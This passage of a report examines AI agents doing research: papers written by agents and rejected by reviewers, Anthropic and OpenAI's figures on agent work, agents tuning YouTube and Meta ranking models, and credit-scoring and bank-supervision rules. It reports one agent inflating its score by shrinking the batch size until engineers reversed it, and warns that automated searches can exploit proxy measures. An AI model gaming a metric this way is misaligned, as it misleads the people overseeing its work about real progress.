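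The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered this part had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

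The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the hypotheses when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few possible warning signals without success, then argued that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called "a huge leap".

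The agents could have recognized the problems from the feedback they received. The AI reviewers available to them raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

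Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had limited the agents. The first agent had spent too little of its budget, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset with a natural shift, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. Otherwise it made much the same mistakes, including running experiments too small to settle the question.

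Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred those. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and the logs of the study whose original paper is now public, so others can check their interpretation.

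### Execution and judgement

Agents get quick feedback on execution. A program either runs or crashes, and a training run ends with a score. Judgement about what to try is harder to learn because it means estimating an experiment's value before running it. Feedback on those estimates may take months and often never comes, since nobody runs the experiments a researcher decided against.

For one speedrun record, a contributor spent about 20 hours studying the model's behaviour before he had a promising hypothesis, and then only three to five hours tuning the change. GPT-5.5, by contrast, produced around 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of a few settings. Making many guesses can partly make up for poor judgement when a trial takes two minutes, but not when it costs millions of dollars, as METR says it may for methods that can only be proven by training a frontier model.

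Clark agrees that AI systems cannot yet come up with radically new ideas, but he doubts they need to. In his view, the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and repair it. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, are rare. Agents that are good at engineering could therefore drive progress by themselves, though more slowly than if they had better ideas. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work on frontier models is open-ended research and how much is improvement on a known measure. If most of it is improvement on a known measure, the rejected papers matter less than they seem to.

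Judgement may also be trainable. The AI reviewers in the study mostly rejected the weak drafts, and a reliable reviewer could supply the reward signal for training better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

### What the laboratories measure about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on the share of their research that agents do. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development,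 and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February, or 1% in March according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

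OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

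Anthropic's 26% is a share of work classified by degree of delegation, while OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio of running times. Neither measures how much faster research has become. Three agents working on the same bug for a day count as three agent-workdays even if two find nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

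Companies' measurements of their own work are still useful for following a trend. Only the companies have the records, and if a company uses the same method each time, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is unlikely to be noise. The level is less certain than the trend because Anthropic's own model did the rating, and a lenient rater would inflate the figure. A share of tasks also differs from a share of progress, since the tasks still left to people may be the ones that limit overall progress. Human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*.

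It is unclear how much the same researchers would have achieved without agents. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown. Surveys don't settle the question either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's claims, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff. Productivity can also be estimated from output. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate depends on a model of how code contributes to research. A direct answer would require something like an experiment in which randomly chosen researchers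 work without agents for a time, and neither company has reported one.

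## Content recommendation and advertising

Recommendation platforms can measure the results of an agent's work better than AI laboratories can, because they can run live tests on millions of users. Even very small gains are worth pursuing. Meta earned just over $196 billion from advertising in 2025, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Bets That Its Ad Machine Can Fund Its AI Dreams* (2026), so a 0.05% increase would add about $98 million a year.

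The agents in this section edit the code of a ranking or retrieval model, or the software that runs it, but they don't choose videos or adverts themselves. In March 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company's core ranking mostly did not yet use language-model designs, according to Digiday's *'Not a big part of the work'*.

### From proposal to live test at YouTube

The YouTube system that Wang and colleagues built has two agents, which share an experiment journal. The offline agent runs the fast loop, using logged data to look for promising changes. The online agent runs the slow loop, deciding which of these changes to try on users. The gated layer design for the watch-page ranker, one of the system's most reliable gains, got through both loops.

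The offline agent starts a new run every day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, schedule training or score finished models. It works in one of three roles (optimizers, architectures or rewards), each with its own instructions and tools. The team split the work because an agent that had to read the whole codebase began to make things up once its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens (word fragments). In the architecture role, the agent typically edits about ten lines of a thousand-line model definition. Its prompt contains the current configuration and the journal, sorted from best to worst offline score. The prompt also includes an instruction to mix exploration, exploitation and innovation. Without it, the agent tended to propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11.

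The agent tried hundreds of designs before finding the gated one. The original model passed its inputs through two ordinary layers in a row, each producing 128 numbers. In the new design, one such layer feeds two smaller ones that produce 32 numbers each. The first computes values, the second computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each value, and the model multiplies each value by its gate. With these gates, a signal can affect the model's output in some situations but not in others.

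The agent writes only its changes to the production configuration, with a short explanation. When the team asked for complete configuration files, the agent often left out settings that should have stayed the same. Short edits also leave room in the prompt for about 100 earlier trials. The software then trains the edited model, measures its loss on evaluation data and records the score in the journal.

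Once a day, the online agent ranks all the candidates in the journal by their offline scores and any live results. It trains candidates that have newly entered the top group, gives them a share of live traffic, and ends the tests of those that have dropped out. Its instructions include safety limits, such as not letting a given metric rise by more than 1%. It adds the live results to the journal so the offline agent can avoid the kinds of change that look good on logged data but fail with users. Engineers then review the results. The gated design raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% and the watch-page metric by 0.14%.

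### Why losses can't be used to compare rewards

Engineers can't use the loss to compare rewards, because changing the reward changes what the model predicts. For example, if an engineer halves every reward in the training data, the best predictions and their errors also halve. A squared-error loss then falls by three quarters, even though the model ranks the videos in the same order.

Rescaling the losses would fix this example, but it would not help when a reward is easier to predict because it leaves out something important, such as users' satisfaction.

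In the reward role, the agent instead queries the user logs for patterns, such as whether people spend longer on videos that others share. It turns a pattern into a new reward formula, trains a model on it, and checks how well the model's predictions match an outcome such as long watches, retention or repeat viewing. Using the same outcome for all candidates makes their scores comparable, but the scores then depend on which outcome is chosen. A reward that gives more weight to watch time will probably do well on a test of long watches, even if it doesn't make users more satisfied.

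For one set of changes, the agents had no offline score, so the online agent adjusted four numbers in the reward formula using only live tests. Within two weeks, it found a combination that improved both the watch-page and YouTube-wide metrics. Engineers had spent several months trying to do this by hand without success.

### Results at YouTube

Wang and colleagues give results for nine changes, with 95% intervals in brackets. A "surface" is a part of the site, such as the watch page. The last two changes are from a second surface, which they don't name.

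| Change | YouTube-wide metric, % | Surface metric, % |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop optimizer | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times faster | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training a further two times faster | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated layers | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined gates | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
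| New reward formula | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17 (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
| FTRL optimizer (second surface) | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Wide & Deep architecture (second surface) | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10 (0.98 to 1.22) |

Six of the nine changes had a detectable effect on YouTube as a whole, ranging from 0.03% to 0.08%. The effects on a single surface were larger, partly because each surface accounts for only some of the site's use and may draw viewers from the others. The unusually large gain of 1.10% came from a well-known architecture that the second surface's model had not been using, which suggests the model had more room for improvement.

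The team compared the agents' changes with all the launches on the surface in the previous six months. On average, an agent's change beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. Every member of the team works for Google, which owns YouTube, and outsiders can't access the data. The comparison also includes only successful changes, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the agents' candidates failed in live tests. Some of the gains came from parts of the model that engineers had neglected, such as the optimizer, which cost too much to tune by hand. Agents are useful for finding such one-time gains.

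The agents ran roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers. The team puts the engineering time per experiment at zero, though people still supply the initial idea and review the results. Language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of an engineer's salary. However, each experiment needs as much computing as one set up by an engineer, so running ten times as many costs ten times as much in training, unless the models train faster. Wang and colleagues don't report the training cost, which is larger than the language-model cost.

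The trial on optimizer settings that showed the value of the journal also tested other parts of the agent's set-up, with six runs of 70 ideas for each version. The choice of language model clearly mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a normalized loss of −0.84 (−1.70 to −0.01), while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash only reached 0.85 (0.66 to 1.05). Without an instruction to act as a brilliant machine-learning scientist, the larger model reached −0.52 (−1.43 to 0.38). The intervals with and without the instruction overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance, although the team calls the instruction critical. The difference between sorting the journal by score and by date could also easily be due to chance.

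### Meta's agents for advertising and search

Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent (REA) works on the models that select adverts for Facebook, Instagram and the company's other apps. An engineer first approves its plan and computing budget. The agent then tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones and spends the rest of the budget on the best combinations. Training can take days, so the agent shuts down after starting a job, and a background system restarts it when the job finishes.

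In the post that introduced REA, Meta claims that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" on six models. Meta doesn't name the accuracy metric, define the baseline or give a result from a live test. It may mean that the agent's improvements were twice as large as those from its usual methods. The heading above the claim refers to "baseline approaches", and doubling the accuracy of its click predictions would be an extraordinary advance for such a mature system.

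The more modest interpretation fits the results in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a very similar agent by many of the people behind REA. On one experimental model, the agent reduced prediction error by 0.44% with a single idea about the architecture, by 0.58% over several rounds of such ideas, and by 2.56% when it also used ideas for more efficient training. Gao and colleagues never mention REA by name, so the two sets of results may come from different systems, but gains of this size are typical for a mature model.

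Meta also claims a fivefold rise in engineers' output, citing two figures. Early users of REA went from one proposal for a model improvement to five in the same period. Three engineers also covered eight models. The company would previously have assigned two engineers to each model, or 16 in total, which is 5.3 times as many. Both figures count proposals, which may still fail in review or in a live test. Early users may also be more enthusiastic than their colleagues, or work on models with more untried ideas.

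Gao and colleagues got their best results by transferring techniques. The agent identified methods that had worked on one ad model and tried them on similar models that nobody had had time to update. This required detailed knowledge of Meta's systems. With access to written procedures for those systems, the agent correctly answered 68% of basic questions about one model and its infrastructure, compared with 16% for an agent with only general machine-learning tools. In November 2026 Meta reported that agents had cut the median computing needed to adapt a technique to a model by a factor of four, and that each engineer could handle three times as many adaptations. EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026) notes that these gains apply to selected combinations of models and techniques.

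Another team at Meta has published a live result. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, describe agents that improved the model behind the suggestions that appear when a user taps the search bar. The agents minimized a weighted error:

L = 0.3 × NE(click) + 0.7 × NE(downstream)

NE is normalized entropy, the model's prediction error divided by that of a model that always predicts the average rate. The second term covers what users do after they click. An earlier version of the system was judged on clicks alone, and the agents improved the score mainly on cases where the user's intended page was obvious. These gains didn't reliably carry over to live use. The team chose the new weights because, in past experiments, better predictions of downstream behaviour had coincided with better live results.

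Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 trials, accepted 325 changes and reduced the weighted error by 3.4%, from 0.6611 to 0.6388. In a live test of just over a week, the new model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. It also beat a freshly retrained version of the old model, so the gain didn't come only from newer data. However, the suggestions took longer to appear. The agents' objective did not include speed, so people had to decide whether the gain was worth the delay.

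The trials used about 360,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $720,000 for a single model. The agents found the best version well before the trials ended.

### KernelEvolve, RecEvolve and EvoRec

KernelEvolve, which REA uses, speeds up Meta's models without changing what they predict. It writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. Meta needs thousands of them because each combination of operation, model design and chip may require its own. KernelEvolve writes hundreds of versions of a kernel, checks their output against a reference program, times them and uses the diagnostics to write better ones.

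Meta uses these kernels in production. They increased the number of predictions per second by over 60% for one ad model on NVIDIA chips, and training speed by over 25% for another on Meta's own chips. With a 60% increase, the same predictions take 37.5% less machine time. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on particular production workloads. Meta gives no live-test figures for the effect on users, but these matter less here because a correct kernel computes the same results faster.

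Meta also trains smaller language models on records of successful searches to make the models better at writing kernels. It calls this feedback loop a "compounding flywheel" but has not published figures on how much each new model improves on the last.

RecEvolve and EvoRec both went through live tests. RecEvolve, a Google system, works on retrieval, the step that picks a shortlist from the whole catalogue before a ranker orders it. The retrieval model turns each user and each item into a list of numbers and selects the items whose numbers best match the user's. During training, it learns to pick out the item a user chose from the others in the same batch. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents completed 41 training runs in about two days and raised a standard measure of ranking quality by 19.9%. The largest single gain came from giving more weight to items that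 people watched for longer. After the best version, the agents made only small adjustments, and none of them helped.

In a separate session, the agent reduced the batch size from about 8,000 to 1,000. The model's scores rose, but only because it now had to find the right item among 1,000 candidates rather than 8,000, which made even a random guess eight times as likely to be right. Engineers noticed the trick and reversed the change.

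In the live test, RecEvolve's best model raised "user satisfaction" by 3.77% and the amount of unique content by 7.44%. Pan and colleagues don't define satisfaction, give confidence intervals or say how long the test lasted. Without a definition, the 3.77% increase can't be compared with YouTube's 0.05%.

EvoRec, from Alibaba, uses agents that search research papers for ideas and edit the model. Every five rounds, they condense what they have learned into written rules for later rounds. One rule is that when progress stalls, the agents should replace the random items used as wrong answers in training with popular ones, which are harder to distinguish from the right answer. This change gave the largest single improvement in a run of 50 rounds. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *EvoRec*) then tested the final model for seven days on a shopping platform in Southeast Asia, with 20% of users in each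 group. Advertising revenue rose by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%. Both results were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the paper reports no confidence intervals, so they could be consistent with true effects anywhere from just above zero to nearly twice the reported size.

### How small gains add up

If each of n changes raises a metric by a fraction g, and the gains last and don't affect one another, the total gain is

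(1 + g)^n − 1

Ten gains of 0.05% compound to 0.5%, and 100 compound to 5.1%. These figures are only illustrative, because none of these platforms has reported a run of 100 such gains. The seven changes on YouTube's watch page would add up to about 0.2% on the YouTube-wide metric.

Real gains often overlap. Two changes may help the model use the same neglected signal, so the second adds little once the first is in place. In Meta's search experiment, a change had to reduce the error by at least 0.0005 to be accepted. If the gains from the 325 accepted changes had added up, the error would have fallen by at least 0.16, but it fell by 0.022. The final model left out some of the accepted changes, and some of those it included made it worse.

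Gains can also fade. Users may click on a new mix of videos or adverts because it is unfamiliar and then return to their old habits, a change that a one-week test would miss. The rest of the system also changes, and Gao et al. found that a gain sometimes disappeared when colleagues updated the baseline model while the agent was still working.

Finally, some gains are not real. Suppose a platform runs live tests on 100 changes, of which 90 do nothing and 10 help. At the usual 95% confidence level, about two of the 90 useless changes (2.5%) will appear to be significant improvements. If the tests detect half of the useful changes, the platform will launch about seven changes, two of which do nothing. The estimated gains will also be too high on average, for the same reason that the best score in an AutoML search is too high. Agents that propose many ideas, most of them weak, would make this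 worse.

A platform can measure the combined effect of its changes by keeping a small group of users on the old system for a year and comparing them with everyone else. Wang and colleagues report each change separately and give no combined figure. Li and colleagues tested all of their agents' changes together in one model, which accounts for overlap between the gains but not for gains fading over time.

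Meta reports much larger gains across the company. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*, Meta credits improvements to its ranking system with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions (such as purchases) on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much of this is due to agents. Ad clicks on Facebook rose by 3.5% in the last quarter of 2025, and in its business update *2026* (2026), Meta attributes that rise to doubling the number of GPUs used to train its main ad model, a more efficient architecture and longer records of users' behaviour.

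### Engagement and satisfaction

Faster optimization can help or harm users, depending on how well the metrics reflect what they want. Platforms have a financial interest in clicks, watch time and other engagement. According to AdExchanger, Susan Li told investors that Meta's revenue depends on offering engaging experiences and on how well it monetizes that engagement. Extra time on an app can therefore be profitable even if users later regret it.

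The platforms reply that people spend time on things they value. Meta cites a 7% rise in views of feed and video posts as an example of AI benefiting its users, and it defines the quality of adverts as how relevant, useful and enjoyable they are. YouTube's rewards include survey answers and retention as well as watch time. Many people who regretted their visits would presumably come back less often, which a retention metric would detect, but it would miss those who keep returning to a habit they would like to give up.

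Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that what users engage with can differ from what they say they want. They asked Twitter users to rate posts chosen by the site's engagement-based ranking and posts from a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more political posts that were angry and hostile, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostile content, though it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The study covers only Twitter in early 2023, before research agents were editing rankers.

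The published results on agents don't settle the matter, because most of their metrics measure behaviour. A rise in searches at Meta could mean that the suggestions were more useful, or that people needed more attempts to find what they wanted. Downstream engagement also improved, which favours the first explanation, but Li and colleagues don't say by how much.

Stated satisfaction is also much harder to measure at this scale. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 16σ²/δ² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ in an outcome with standard deviation σ. If 70% of users say they are satisfied, σ² is 0.21, and a relative fall of 0.05% gives a δ of 0.00035. The platform would need about 27 million survey answers per group to detect it. It records clicks and watch time for that many people automatically, but is unlikely to get that many survey answers. A series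 of changes could each raise engagement measurably while lowering satisfaction by too little for a test to detect.

Agents could also help with this problem by searching for the combination of signals that best predicts survey answers instead of long watches. YouTube's engineers have around a hundred signals they could combine into a reward, far too many to explore by hand. The company would have to choose that objective and accept some loss of engagement if engagement conflicts with better survey answers.

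A platform could also detect small losses in satisfaction that add up by comparing other users with the small group kept on the old system. If 100 changes each lowered satisfaction by 0.05%, the total fall would be about 5%, and detecting it would take only about 2,700 survey answers from each group. The platform could run this survey every year, by choice or because a regulator required it.

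## Credit scoring and fraud detection

Credit models are hard for software to improve without human supervision, because a lender usually has to wait more than a year to find out whether a change worked, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A video platform, by comparison, can find out in about a week whether a change to its ranker worked. Fraud detection gives faster answers than credit scoring, but a bank still doesn't learn what would have happened with the payments it blocked.

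### Building a default model

A default model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay, so its developer must first define what counts as failure. In *LendNova*, Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues (2026) used the records of about a million Canadians from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. They took each person's file as it stood just before a credit card application and followed the new account for 18 months. They counted a borrower as having defaulted if, within those 18 months, payments fell 90 days behind or the lender wrote off the debt.

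The developer then chooses features, such as income, existing debts and recent applications for credit. Each feature has to be available when the lender makes its decision. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype trained on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Tiwari removed the size of the borrower's last payment from the data because nobody knows it when the loan is made. A model that used it would do very well in tests but would be useless for judging applications.

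The traditional way to turn features into a probability is a scorecard. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, uses an artificial one with a single feature, the share of their credit limit that applicants are using. The scorecard sorts applicants into three bins and gives each bin a weight of evidence:

WoE = ln[P(bin | good) / P(bin | bad)]

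"Good" borrowers repay and "bad" ones default. The bin for people using more than 80% of their limit has a weight of −0.4, which means that good borrowers are about two thirds as likely as bad ones to fall into it. The probability of default (PD) is then

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2.0 − 0.8 × WoE

For an applicant using 90% of the limit, the log-odds of default (z) are −1.68, which gives a probability of default (PD) of 15.7%. This converts to a score of 536, so the lender, which requires at least 550, refuses the application. Real scorecards add up the weights of many features. Boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost, can also find features that matter in combination, but their predictions are harder to explain.

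A model can rank applicants well and still give the wrong probabilities, so developers calibrate it by adjusting its predictions to match observed default rates. Tiwari trained an XGBoost model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. Training gave defaults extra weight because they were the minority, which inflated the predicted probabilities of default. Counting every default four times, for example, turns a true probability of 20% into a prediction of about 50%. Calibration cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, from 0.2157 to 0.1273. Predicting the 2018 average default rate of 15.75% for every borrower would have scored 0.1327, only slightly worse than the calibrated model.

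The model ranks borrowers by risk better than chance. Given a random pair of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigns the defaulter the higher risk 71% of the time. However, its features include the interest rate and risk grade that Lending Club had already assigned, so some of this performance comes from the platform's own assessment.

Before a bank uses such a model, staff who didn't build it check that it is sound, in a step called model validation. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether its applicants have changed and whether defaults still match the predictions.

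### Production use, prototypes and vendor claims

AutoML can build features, choose a type of model, and tune and calibrate it. Agents can also write the code and draft the documentation. People still decide what counts as a default, which data the model may use and where to set the cut-off.

Supervisors have documented that banks use machine learning, but not how many banks let software redesign their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, reported in December 2025 that some banks were using sophisticated models to improve lending decisions and detect fraud in real time, according to Reg Report's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of their AI uses involved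 fully autonomous decisions. A bank whose engineers tune its fraud model by hand could count towards the 75%.

The OCC has since become more encouraging. In May 2026 it wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). This shows what the supervisor will tolerate but doesn't establish how banks are using these systems.

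Most published accounts of these systems are written by their developers. LendNova translates coded credit bureau records into plain English, uses a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and predicts default from those numbers. This avoids the cost of building features by hand or buying them from the bureau. Shamsi and colleagues, most of whom work at the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple, call it the "first practical deployment" of language models for this purpose at industrial scale. But they tested it on past records, which doesn't show that a lender relies on it to decide applications. CredWise leaves every decision to a human reviewer, and Tiwari calls it an academic prototype.

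Li and colleagues at Baidu make broader claims for FM Agent, the evolutionary system described earlier. They say it can invent features, combine models and build a complete system from raw data, and they name financial risk control as one application of machine learning. Its headline machine-learning score comes from Kaggle competitions, where the organisers already have the right answers, but a lender's main difficulty is that it doesn't have them.

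### What a lower default rate is worth

Lenders calculate the expected loss on a loan as

expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed when the borrower defaults.

On $1 billion of loans with a loss given default of 60%, a lender's expected loss is $24 million at a default rate of 4.0%. If the default rate falls to 3.8%, the expected loss is $22.8 million, a saving of $1.2 million.

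A lender can reduce defaults by refusing more people, but it loses the interest that most of them would have paid. A better model lets it lend the same amount to safer borrowers. The lender could cut its default rate from 4.0% to 3.8% by replacing one loan in every hundred, swapping borrowers with a 24% chance of default for borrowers with a 4% chance.

Searching for such a change costs little, judging by the tabular-data agents described earlier. Most of the cost is likely to be staff time spent preparing data, validating the new model and getting it approved.

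### Delayed outcomes

Cardholders who notice a payment they didn't make usually dispute it within days or weeks. A team that waits for the results of each change before making the next can complete about 130 rounds in ten years if fraud labels take four weeks, but six if it has to wait 18 months to see which borrowers default.

Agents can run experiments without waiting, by testing thousands of ideas on old loans. Those tests are a proxy, because they measure how a model would have done under past conditions. In Tiwari's data, 23.1% of the 2017 loans defaulted but only 15.8% of the 2018 loans did. Even this fall may be misleading, because Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or that the platform had written off. Many of the 2018 loans were probably still running when the data ended, which would explain why the dataset has 169,300 loans from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018.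 Loans that end within a year or so are unlikely to be typical.

A live test requires many loans as well as a long time. By the rule of thumb used earlier for satisfaction surveys, detecting a fall in the default rate from 4.0% to 3.8% takes about 150,000 loans in each group. If the loans average $10,000, the lender in the example has only 100,000 loans in total, too few to detect that fall reliably even though it would save the lender $1.2 million a year.

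A lender could compare two credit-scoring models more efficiently by testing only the applicants on whom they disagree. If applicants approved only by the first model default at 24% and those approved only by the second at 4%, about 50 loans to each group would be enough to show which model is better. But the lender would have to make loans that one of its models rejects, and it would still have to wait 18 months for the results.

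Fully testing a long-horizon model takes a long time, so the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommends that banks also use "early warning" measures that start soon after the model is introduced. One such measure could be whether borrowers miss their first payment. This works well for monitoring, but it is a risky target for an automated search, which might favour models that approve borrowers who pay for six months and then stop.

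### Missing outcomes

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the training data consist of people whom an earlier model or loan officer approved.

Suppose loan officers used to approve self-employed applicants only if they had large savings, which the officers checked but didn't record. The self-employed borrowers in the data default at 3%, below the average of 4%. An automated research system will then produce a model that treats self-employment as a sign of low risk and approves many more self-employed people, including those without savings, who might default at 12%. Testing the model on held-out loans can't reveal the mistake, because the same officers screened those loans. A longer search is more likely to find patterns like this, and all of them will improve the model's test score.

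Bureau data help only when another lender accepted the applicant. Shamsi and colleagues don't label anyone without card accounts or enough data, so the model can't learn from those people's outcomes. Statisticians also use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes from applicants who look similar, but that would fail here because the data don't include savings.

The most reliable solution, though expensive, is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. A thousand loans of $5,000, with a default rate of 20% and a loss given default of 60%, have an expected loss of $600,000 before interest, half the annual saving in the earlier example.

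Fraud systems have the same problem, but at a lower cost. When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. If it trains the next model only on payments that went through, the data will contain few examples of the frauds it already catches, and the new model may miss them. The bank can let through a small random share of suspicious payments, choosing small ones to limit the loss. Criminals also change their methods in response to the model, so a fraud detector needs frequent retraining just to maintain its performance.

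### Validation and model changes

Because tests on past loans can miss such mistakes, US supervisors have long expected someone other than the developer to examine a bank's models. Under the 2011 guidance, issued in Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, validators review a model's design and assumptions, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They also need enough authority to get the model changed.

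In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is shorter than SR 11-7 and leaves more decisions to the banks.

| Topic | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
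| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Timing depends on the model and how often it changes |
| Material changes | Should go through validation | One factor in deciding when and how to validate |
| Use before validation | Only where validation isn't feasible, with extra controls | Possible in cases such as urgent business need, with extra controls |
| Independence | Generally validators with no part in development or use | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
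| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Under SR 26-2, a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. SR 11-7 included guidance that only approved people should be able to change a model's code and that every change should be logged. SR 26-2 omits this guidance, but a bank that lets agents edit code overnight needs those controls more than banks did in 2011.

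SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks are expected to work out suitable controls themselves. The guidance covers an ordinary scorecard built by an agent, but not the agent itself. The bank can validate each model the agent produces, but it has no supervisory standard for the process that produces them. LendNova would probably be covered, since it uses a language model to predict a number, not to generate text.

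When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents (OCC, 2026). By October, the agencies were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

The OCC then published a framework for its examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. The framework covers ordinary banking uses of AI and creates no new requirements. Examiners are to judge a system by the harm its failure could do. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Greenberg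 Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that systems that release fraud holds may also get closer attention.

Under the framework, it may also not be enough to validate a system once if new prompts, model updates or a vendor's modifications change its behaviour, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). If an agent found one worthwhile change a week and each took 60 hours to validate, a single model would need 3,120 hours of validation a year, more than one full-time employee could provide. The bank could instead combine a year's changes into one release, but would then gain little from the agent's speed.

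### Do agents help with validation?

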